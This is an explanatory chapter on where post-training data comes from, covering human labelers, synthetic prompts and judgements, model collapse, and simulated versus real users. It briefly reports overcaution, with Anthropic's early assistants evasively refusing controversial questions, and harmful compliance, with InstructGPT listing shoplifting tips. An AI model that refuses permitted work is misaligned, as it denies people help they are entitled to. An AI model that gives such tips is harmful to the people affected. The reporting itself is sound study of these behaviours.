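When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It did worse on requests with several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

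The researchers attribute the hedging to their labeling instructions and the sock answer to the prompts, few of which contained a false premise. Even labelers with good judgement can't teach a model to correct false premises if the prompts rarely contain them. The researchers expected both faults to shrink if people deliberately looked for prompts that made the model fail.

More seriously, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave a paragraph of tips, whereas GPT-3 continued the prompt with more questions. InstructGPT's compliance followed from OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first in the training data. The researchers worried that a model taught to refuse harmful requests would refuse innocent ones too. They also thought the right refusals would depend on the product a customer was building.

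The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", so the win rates use a different standard from the one the reward model learned. Prioritizing harmlessness probably had little effect on the overall figures, because few customer prompts raised the issue. Prioritizing truthfulness may have mattered more, since a fluent invented answer can look helpful.

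### Four groups of people

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of particular people, not with "human values" in general. They describe four groups who influenced the result.

About 40 labelers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses, and 19 of them answered an anonymous demographic survey. Fourteen of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. About half were men, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American. Since fewer than half the labelers responded, these figures describe the team only roughly.

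The researchers chose the labelers, wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They write that "we are aligning to our preferences" and, by extension, to OpenAI's.

The customers decided which tasks the model was trained on. They were mostly thinking of their own products, and their interests could differ from those of the products' users. For example, a company might want a model that keeps users on its site for as long as possible, which the users may not want. The training prompts came only from the Playground, so they included few of the messages that the public sent to customers' products.

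For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API customers from a waitlist. The list started with OpenAI's own employees, so it over-represented people in their networks.

### What role the labelers played

The labelers were unrepresentative, and whether that matters depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Labelers can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature, because they represent the public.

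Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because OpenAI chose labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. On that view, a labeler who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake, and a demographically balanced team would serve no purpose. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better, since Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" meant.

This weakens the claim that human data carries people's preferences, because labelers comparing outputs under OpenAI's system were partly judging what OpenAI wanted. Coyne also criticises the instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because it doesn't say whether labelers should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. All 19 labelers in OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. That only partly answers the criticism, since each labeler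 could have had a clear idea of the task that differed from the others'.

OpenAI had little chance to find out, because most comparisons were judged by only one person. With a single label, nobody can tell whether people disagree about a request or the labeler was careless or had no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested how much this can matter in two datasets. When they removed people who gave highly inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people made up many of the recorded judgements on the spot, especially those about values. Their figure concerns harm and shouldn't be applied to other kinds of choices, such as which of two shopping lists is better. Still, adding more labelers is not enough if developers can't tell which answers reflect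 a settled view.

### What the held-out labelers can tell us

The labelers who judged the main test had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only to please those 40 people. OpenAI checked this with its unscreened labelers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

The result therefore probably did not depend on the habits of individual labelers or on the screening. The reward models' accuracy in predicting the preferences of labelers outside their training data also supports this.

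But the held-out labelers came from the same two suppliers, were also paid to judge answers to other people's requests, and had no use for those answers. Their agreement can't show that the customers who wrote the prompts, or people outside this workforce, would have made the same choices. OpenAI acknowledged that testing this would require broader groups, which the PRISM project later recruited from many countries.

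An average over customers' prompts also hides disagreements about values. Only 0.8% of the test prompts asked for a moral judgement. If a group of people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time on all other prompts but only 15% of the time on those, its overall win rate with them would still be above 84%, and the drop from 85% would be well within the margin of error. The evaluation is good evidence that many people like a model that does what they ask, but it provides very little evidence about questions on which people's values differ.

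### Whose opinions the later models matched

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans, with 1 meaning an exact match.

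The table shows scores for davinci, a pretrained GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model's answers were closest to those of liberals and better-off people, but only because its match with them had worsened less than its match with other groups. Much of the overall decline probably occurred because the model gave more than 99% of the probability to one option on most questions, while people in every group disagree among themselves. For example, it expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among Democrats.

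Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resemble InstructGPT's labelers, who were young and well educated. They warn against concluding that the labelers caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workers behind its commercial models. Another reason for doubt is that few of the InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey were American, so they are not an obvious source of American liberal opinion. The survey included no one over 65, a group the models matched poorly, but models trained without human feedback also matched that group poorly. A model from AI21 Labs that had been tuned on human feedback still resembled the pretrained ones, which suggests that the shift depends on how a developer collects and uses the feedback. The test also used multiple-choice questions, and a model may express different opinions in conversation.

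Developers have since tried asking the public more directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to use public input in training a model. OpenAI has published its intended model behaviour since 2024 in the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company revises this document partly in response to public feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed parts of it where they disagreed. In Coyne's terms, the respondents provided evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI decided what to change.

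## Generating the data with models instead of people

In December 2022, eleven months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, two groups of researchers published methods that used a language model to do much of the work InstructGPT's labelers had done. Others followed, and a model can now produce any part of a training example in place of a person.

### Prompts

GPT-3's tendency to continue a request with more requests made it a poor assistant, but it is useful to anyone who needs a supply of them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then repeated four steps:

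1. It drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 marked which new instructions were classification tasks, where only a few answers are possible.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise the inputs were lopsided. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
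4. The program discarded any instruction that shared too much wording with an existing one, or that mentioned things like images, which GPT-3 couldn't process.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples of them. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still brought it close to an early InstructGPT model that learned from human demonstrations. The people who wrote 252 new instructions graded the models' answers to them, and the fine-tuned GPT-3's share of acceptable answers was only five percentage points lower.

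Performance almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. When Wang and colleagues kept the prompts but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, the result improved by 10%, so GPT-3 had evidently written better prompts than answers.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated data without human-written tasks. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Normally the software supplies the marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes the response. Xu and colleagues supplied only the first marker. The model predicts the next token, and a user's message usually follows that marker, so the model wrote a user's message. They then sent this message back in the normal way to get a response.

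The method works even on models whose developers masked the prompts during fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models still memorise what instructions typically look like, but they don't offer a definite explanation.

Two of Meta's Llama 3 chat models produced four million pairs of prompts and responses in this way. A thousand pairs cost about $0.12 with the 8-billion-parameter model and $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter one. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller model wrote three million prompts in about an hour and a half, then needed 50 hours to respond to them.

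Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on this data and on several public datasets. They compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model judges each response against one from GPT-4 Turbo. These win rates include a correction for length:

| Fine-tuning data | Who wrote the prompts | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Llama 3 70B | 300,000 | 25.1% |
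| WildChat | ChatGPT users | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 112,000 | 9.7% |
| UltraChat | Models | 208,000 | 8.3% |

Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B, which had more than ten million training examples and preference tuning as well, scored 22.9%.

The table doesn't show that models write better prompts than people, because the datasets also differ in which model wrote the responses. OpenAI's models wrote those in WildChat and ShareGPT, and Llama 3 wrote those in Magpie. A fair test would have one model respond to both sets of prompts, and other researchers later tried this.

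More than half of Magpie's prompts asked for information, and few required reasoning. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the model trained on them scored 47.9%, compared with 71.7% for Meta's version. Xu and colleagues could steer the prompts by first telling the model that it was, for instance, a mathematics assistant. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%, but someone first had to notice the shortage of reasoning prompts. Wang and colleagues similarly expected their own method to help most with common kinds of request and to be brittle on unusual ones.

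### Responses

If better answers to the same prompts help, the next step is to have the best available model write all the answers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave the 175 Self-Instruct tasks to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them to produce Alpaca took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's responses 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

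Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, is known as distillation. Alpaca, which was trained this way, picked up its teacher's style, including its short answers, but stated falsehoods more often. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. This is probably in part because a small model can learn to answer as confidently as its teacher without having the teacher's knowledge.

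OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's 52,000 answers. OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF, so labelers' judgements had already shaped the answers that Alpaca imitated. When a dataset generated by such a model works as well as a human-written one, this suggests that human judgements can be reused, but it doesn't show that a model could have done without them from the start.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used text that people had written for the web as responses and had a model write an instruction for each one. The model then selected the best pairs for fine-tuning. After two rounds, their version of LLaMA beat all other LLaMA versions on the Alpaca leaderboard that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

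### Judgements

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced this to the company's workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They replaced the workers' judgements of harm with a model's, guided by about ten written principles that they called a constitution.

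The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful responds to prompts that workers wrote to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then instruct the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and to rewrite the response without it. In the rewrite, the model advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The researchers repeat the critique and rewrite several times with principles drawn at random, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.

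In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better fits one of the principles, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model. Training then continues as in RLHF. The paper named this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness; the reward model still learned helpfulness from human comparisons.

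Workers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on human judgements of harm. But Bai and colleagues had told these workers to choose the less evasive response when both were equally harmless, while the earlier workers had rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from defining the task better. People could have relabelled everything under the new definition, but that takes weeks of paid work, whereas researchers using a constitution can change a sentence and run the program again.

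InstructGPT's researchers wrote instructions describing what they wanted, and human labelers interpreted them. In Constitutional AI, a model interprets a list of written principles instead. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a larger group should eventually write them. A model can apply the principles consistently to tens of thousands of cases, but doing so provides no new evidence about what anyone outside Anthropic wants.

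*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended AI feedback from judging harm to judging responses in general. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets, some written by ChatGPT users and some by models. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each prompt. GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. The scores yield 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

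To see whether GPT-4 judged as people do, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. A judge can reach these rates and still be consistently biased in one direction.

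Their reward models provide a better test of what human comparisons add. One learned only from GPT-4's scores, and the other also from three collections of human comparisons. The researchers tested how well each predicted people's choices:

| Test data | GPT-4's scores only | With human comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
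| Reddit answers (SHP) | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT, answers based on web searches | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The added human comparisons came from the first three collections and helped on those, but they made almost no difference on WebGPT, which neither reward model had trained on. They seem to have taught the reward model how those particular collections were labelled, rather than something about people's preferences that GPT-4's scores had missed. A single outside test is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that human comparisons are generally more informative than GPT-4's scores.

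Cui and colleagues then used PPO and AI feedback to train a 13-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, its average win rate on three tests was 69.7%, up from 52.9%. On a sample of 266 comparisons, its win rate was 64.3% when people judged and 67.3% when GPT-4 did. The differences between people and GPT-4 were larger on some individual tests. On one, people preferred the new model 46% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 61% of the time, while on another people preferred it more often than GPT-4 did.

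### What recent recipes do

In *Self-Instruct* and *Alpaca*, a model wrote one answer per prompt and a program removed the obvious failures. Current pipelines use models at many more points. Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* lists writing new prompts, editing existing ones, responding, judging and filtering. The datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca's to about 500 million in Tülu 3's and about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning.

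Early systems had a model judge two responses by comparing the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. Developers now usually have the judge reason in writing before it chooses. Since late 2024, many have also used rubrics, which are checklists that a model writes for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It includes strict rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and looser principles, such as using engaging language. A model grades each response against the rubric, and the grade serves as the reward. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no right answer, and Lambert reports that it has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

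A model can also help correct its own attempts. To train the coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor had a judge search the model's attempts for common bugs and insert a hint wherever it found one. With the hint in its context, the model gives different probabilities to the tokens of its own attempt. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint.

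Developers also continue to train models with written principles. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies. NVIDIA still uses human comparisons, which it bought from Scale AI, and combines them with feedback from models.

### Why models replaced most hired writers

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, only people could write good enough answers or judge them reliably. Lambert says models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were still too unreliable to produce or check training data. Models at the level of GPT-4 could do both, and within a year or two they wrote far better answers than people did. A specialist might still have matched them in one field, but hardly anyone could have matched them across thousands of requests about tax law, poetry and Python.

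Models are also much cheaper than people. Lambert's figures for 2026 put the cost of one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one from a strong model at less than a cent. Models keep getting better and cheaper, while people's wages stay roughly constant.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback is biased but not very noisy. Suppose people pick the better of two responses 70% of the time and make their mistakes at random. A model picks the better one 90% of the time, but always gets it wrong when the worse response has more bullet points. On a randomly chosen pair, the model is more likely to be right. But over ten thousand pairs, the people's random mistakes largely cancel out, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to rank responses correctly. The model's mistakes don't cancel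 out, so a reward model trained on its choices learns to give higher scores to responses with more bullet points, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of them.

But people's mistakes aren't always random. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, and more comparisons from the same workers would have reinforced that preference. Human data has the advantage Lambert describes only when different people make different mistakes.

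In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert divides the work as follows:

- Synthetic data has largely won for the responses used in supervised fine-tuning. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.
- The evidence is mixed for preference data. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs about as well as human comparisons, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as an important competitive advantage.
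- In evaluation, models do most of the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers.

The laboratories' behaviour is weak evidence that human comparisons are better, because outsiders can't see the data or what it contributed. Lambert says human data might give developers finer control over real products, but that nobody has studied this. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

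### The same budget spent on people or on models

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use the same number of examples of each, which ignores the difference in price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (*Human or Synthetic?*, 2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each source. They trained three pretrained models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to be helpful in conversation and to summarise Reddit posts. They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then DPO on the preference pairs.

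The human comparisons came from public collections, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and Stiennon and colleagues' data for summaries. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote a user's message or a Reddit post as a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two responses or summaries. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote determined which was preferred.

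| Data | Cost per example | Examples for $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | $1.30 | 307 |
| Synthetic, helpfulness | $0.0102 | About 39,000 |
| Synthetic, summarization | $0.0194 | About 20,600 |

Even the synthetic price could be lower, because the 32 votes account for about 99% of it. With one vote per pair, a helpfulness example would cost about 0.05 cents.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the test data. On both tasks, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

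Human data helped very little at the same budgets, because $1,000 buys only 769 comparisons. Small amounts made Qwen worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and recovered only after about 6,000.

The researchers then spent $13,000 on 10,000 comparisons made by people. On helpfulness, the human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

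Mixing human and synthetic data almost always worked less well than using the better of the two alone, and sometimes less well than using either. The researchers tried spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. For helpfulness, the 95% split paid for 9,500 human comparisons and nearly 64,000 synthetic ones. The results are some evidence against mixing the two without selecting examples, but the study did not test adding a few human comparisons chosen for cases that models get wrong.

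One human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), made all three models less helpful than they were before training on it. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another on the same thread but still scored higher. Comments can score well because they are funny or visible as well as because they give useful advice, and they don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score did not fix the problem. Human judgements aren't necessarily useful for training if people weren't judging what the developer wants to know.

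### How far the result can be trusted

The study's main weakness is that a model judged the outcome. If training on human comparisons improved responses in ways that people would rate higher but gpt-oss-20b would not, the win rates would not reflect it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether human data carries preferences that synthetic data misses.

Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, not far above chance. With samples of 50, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. A second, larger model agreed with the judge on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of summarization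 comparisons. The finding that human data never catches up on summarization therefore comes from a task where neither people nor models agree much about which summary is better.

The judge's instructions may also have favoured synthetic data on that task. They ranked conciseness and clean format above coverage and accuracy, and excluded whether a summary captured the poster's voice. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the mixtures wrote even shorter summaries and won less often.

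The synthetic data also had the advantage of resembling the test data in style and length. The researchers gave its generator a sample conversation or post as a style example, then filtered the results to match the lengths in the collections the tests came from. HelpSteer3's conversations came from elsewhere and are several times longer. This advantage is partly a real benefit of synthetic data, since a developer who knows what users will ask can tailor data in the same way. But it makes the comparison a poor guide to how the two sources would perform on requests nobody had anticipated.

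Some choices put synthetic data at a disadvantage. The generator had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models in 2026. The researchers suggest that its quality determined where the curves flattened, so a stronger generator might reach a higher level. The price of $1.30 came from an older Anthropic project that paid workers to provoke harmful responses, and is probably too low for HelpSteer3, where at least three people judged every pair. At Lambert's upper figure of $10 each, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost $100,000.

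The cost advantage is so large that none of these objections is likely to reverse the result for small budgets. The result at $13,000 is less certain. The study also can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the judgements, because people supplied both in HelpSteer3 and models supplied both in the synthetic data.

### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the outputs of other models will get steadily worse, which is called model collapse. Suppose 1% of human texts use some unusual phrasing, and a new model trains on 100 texts written by a model that uses it equally often. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrasing is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies the frequencies in its data will never use the phrasing, and neither will any later model trained only on its outputs. As more phrasings are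 lost this way, variety shrinks with each generation. Mistakes can also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's errors and adds new ones.

The example assumes that each generation learns only from the previous one and that nothing checks the texts in between. Lambert associates collapse with this kind of training, on unfiltered, repetitive outputs from a single model. If developers keep the original human texts in the data, later models can still learn the unusual phrasing. Using several different teachers helps because they are unlikely to lose the same things. Filtering helps when the filter has information that the generator lacks, for example when a program runs the generated code and discards what fails. A filter that always preferred one style would make the narrowing worse.

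Lambert concludes that developers can use synthetic data at scale without the catastrophic decline that the strongest versions of the argument predict. Post-training often avoids the conditions for such a decline, because a student model typically learns from one round of answers by a stronger teacher, and people wrote at least some of the prompts.

In the largest experiment, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their synthetic data included web pages rephrased by a model and textbook chapters written by a model from scratch. Training on rephrased pages alone caused no collapse, but it was no better than training on the original web text. When there was plenty of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster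 than web text alone. Training only on the generated textbooks gave clearly worse results, and the textbook mixtures followed the pattern that theories of collapse predict.

The difference fits the mechanism, since a rephrased page, unlike a generated chapter, keeps what a person chose to write about. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many rounds.

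Generated data can lack variety even after a single round, though the problem is milder. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a different persona for each conversation, but it still reused a small number of templates. Their filter discarded any conversation containing a five-word sequence that appeared in more than 5% of the data. It removed one conversation that began "I've been thinking a lot about politics recently" but kept one that began "I've been thinking a lot about the role of digital platforms".

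## What real users' messages contain that simulated ones lack

The argument for collecting requests from people is that their messages contain goals, omissions, moods and reactions that a model imitating a user does not reproduce, so an assistant trained on imitations learns to handle the wrong requests. Showing that real and simulated messages differ does not show that the difference affects the trained assistant. Testing that requires comparing two assistants trained in the same way, one on people's messages and one on a model's.

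Much of the evidence comes from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and 25 models on the website Chatbot Arena. WildChat contains people's conversations with ChatGPT. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, from users in 192 countries, though nearly a fifth were near-duplicates. Most of the people in these two collections presumably wanted answers to what they asked, unlike the volunteers who wrote for OpenAssistant.

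### One teacher for both sets of prompts

When Xu and colleagues compared Magpie's model-written prompts with WildChat's, the responses also came from different models. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took the first message of each LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation and dropped toxic conversations and duplicates, which left 453,889 messages. Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, then each responded to all of them. Magpie's developers had used the same two models for two of their own sets, so the researchers could compare human-written and model-written prompts with responses from the same model.

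They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples. GPT-4 scored the resulting models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

| Teacher | Examples | Magpie's prompts | People's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

In a third comparison, with 300,000 examples, people's prompts scored 6.54 and Magpie's scored 6.40. But the two sets of prompts had different teachers, since a smaller Llama model had answered Magpie's.

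The selection method may have favoured people's prompts. To cut that set to size, the researchers had a model grade the responses and kept the highest-graded examples, which were the top 11% in the smallest comparison. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model trained on all 453,671 Gemma examples still scored 6.40, compared with 5.82 for one trained on Magpie's 200,000, which Magpie's developers had filtered.

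The responses mattered much more than the prompts. Ma and colleagues also trained a model on the responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which people received in 2023. It scored 4.10 with a randomly chosen response for each prompt and 4.15 with the best available one, both lower than with any set of model-written prompts they tried. The model scored 6.82 when trained on new responses from Llama 3.1 405B to the full set of prompts. Better responses therefore raised the score by about 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 from using people's prompts.

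The researchers also trained four pretrained models on their full Llama set and on a Magpie set of 300,000 conversations, and three of the models did better with the Llama set. The exception, OLMo 2 13B, scored 6.49 with people's prompts and 6.85 with Magpie's. With people's prompts it did better on the opening questions (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the follow-ups (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that their examples were single exchanges, while Magpie's had several turns. That can't fully explain the result, because the other three models did better on follow-ups as well when trained on people's prompts.

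These results rest on one benchmark and one source of human prompts. The group that released LMSYS-Chat-1M also built MT-Bench, so the test may suit the kind of request that Chatbot Arena's visitors make. The experiment also doesn't show why people's prompts help. People may ask for things that a model would not generate, but their prompts may simply cover more topics or be harder, and a better generator could achieve both.

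A larger comparison seems to favour model-written prompts. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B separately on each of 15 datasets, using up to 230,000 examples from each. Its average score on 16 benchmarks was 50.7 before fine-tuning, 51.7 with WildChat, 54.6 with Magpie and 57.8 with the researchers' own synthetic data on the humanities and social sciences.

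But Peng and colleagues kept ChatGPT's original responses in WildChat, so its score reflects those older responses as well as people's prompts. Evol-Instruct also has ChatGPT's responses, but a model developed its prompts from existing ones. It scored 51.0. Comparing these two datasets is the closest the study comes to a fair comparison, and their scores differ too little to mean much.

HSS-Synth also depends on human writing. A model writes a prompt to fit each web document, as in Li and colleagues' backtranslation method, so the prompts cover subjects that people chose to write about. The model then answers each prompt with access to the document, which raised the average from 55.2 to 57.8.

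### People and simulators with the same task

Besides writing a first message, users react to the model's answers. Developers who want whole conversations often simulate the user by giving a model a goal, such as returning an order, and telling it to play the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop. The agent can look up and change records in a database, but has to follow the company's policies. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. A model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers across the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, which used GPT-5.2.

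The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% of the time with the top ones.

Differences in the transcripts may explain this. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. In the researchers' example, a simulated customer supplies her full name, email address, order number and order date at once. A real customer would typically ask for help with a return "under Sarah", and the agent would have to find out the rest. People also complained more openly. One called the agent's refusal to waive a fee ridiculous, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else.

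More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent into an index on which 100 is a perfect match. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small test, telling GPT-5-mini about people's habits brought some of its own habits closer to theirs, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

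The success rates are somewhat uncertain because people often disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. The participants were also playing a role, so the study shows how people phrase and pursue a goal they are given, but not what they would have asked for themselves.

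Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Both groups wrote about the same number of words per turn, so simulators aren't always as wordy as Zhou and colleagues found.

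Simulated users were not always easier to serve than real ones. The agent succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five trial runs with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance may account for part of this. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that seemed impossible with simulated users were probably only difficult.

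The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap between dialects was 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who tested only with simulated users would not have noticed the difference between dialects.

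Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the user alone in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood things or did only part of what was needed. Assistants have to cope with such mistakes, but some may have come from the experiment, because participants could misread their instruction sheets, which real customers don't have.

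### Conversations that people started themselves

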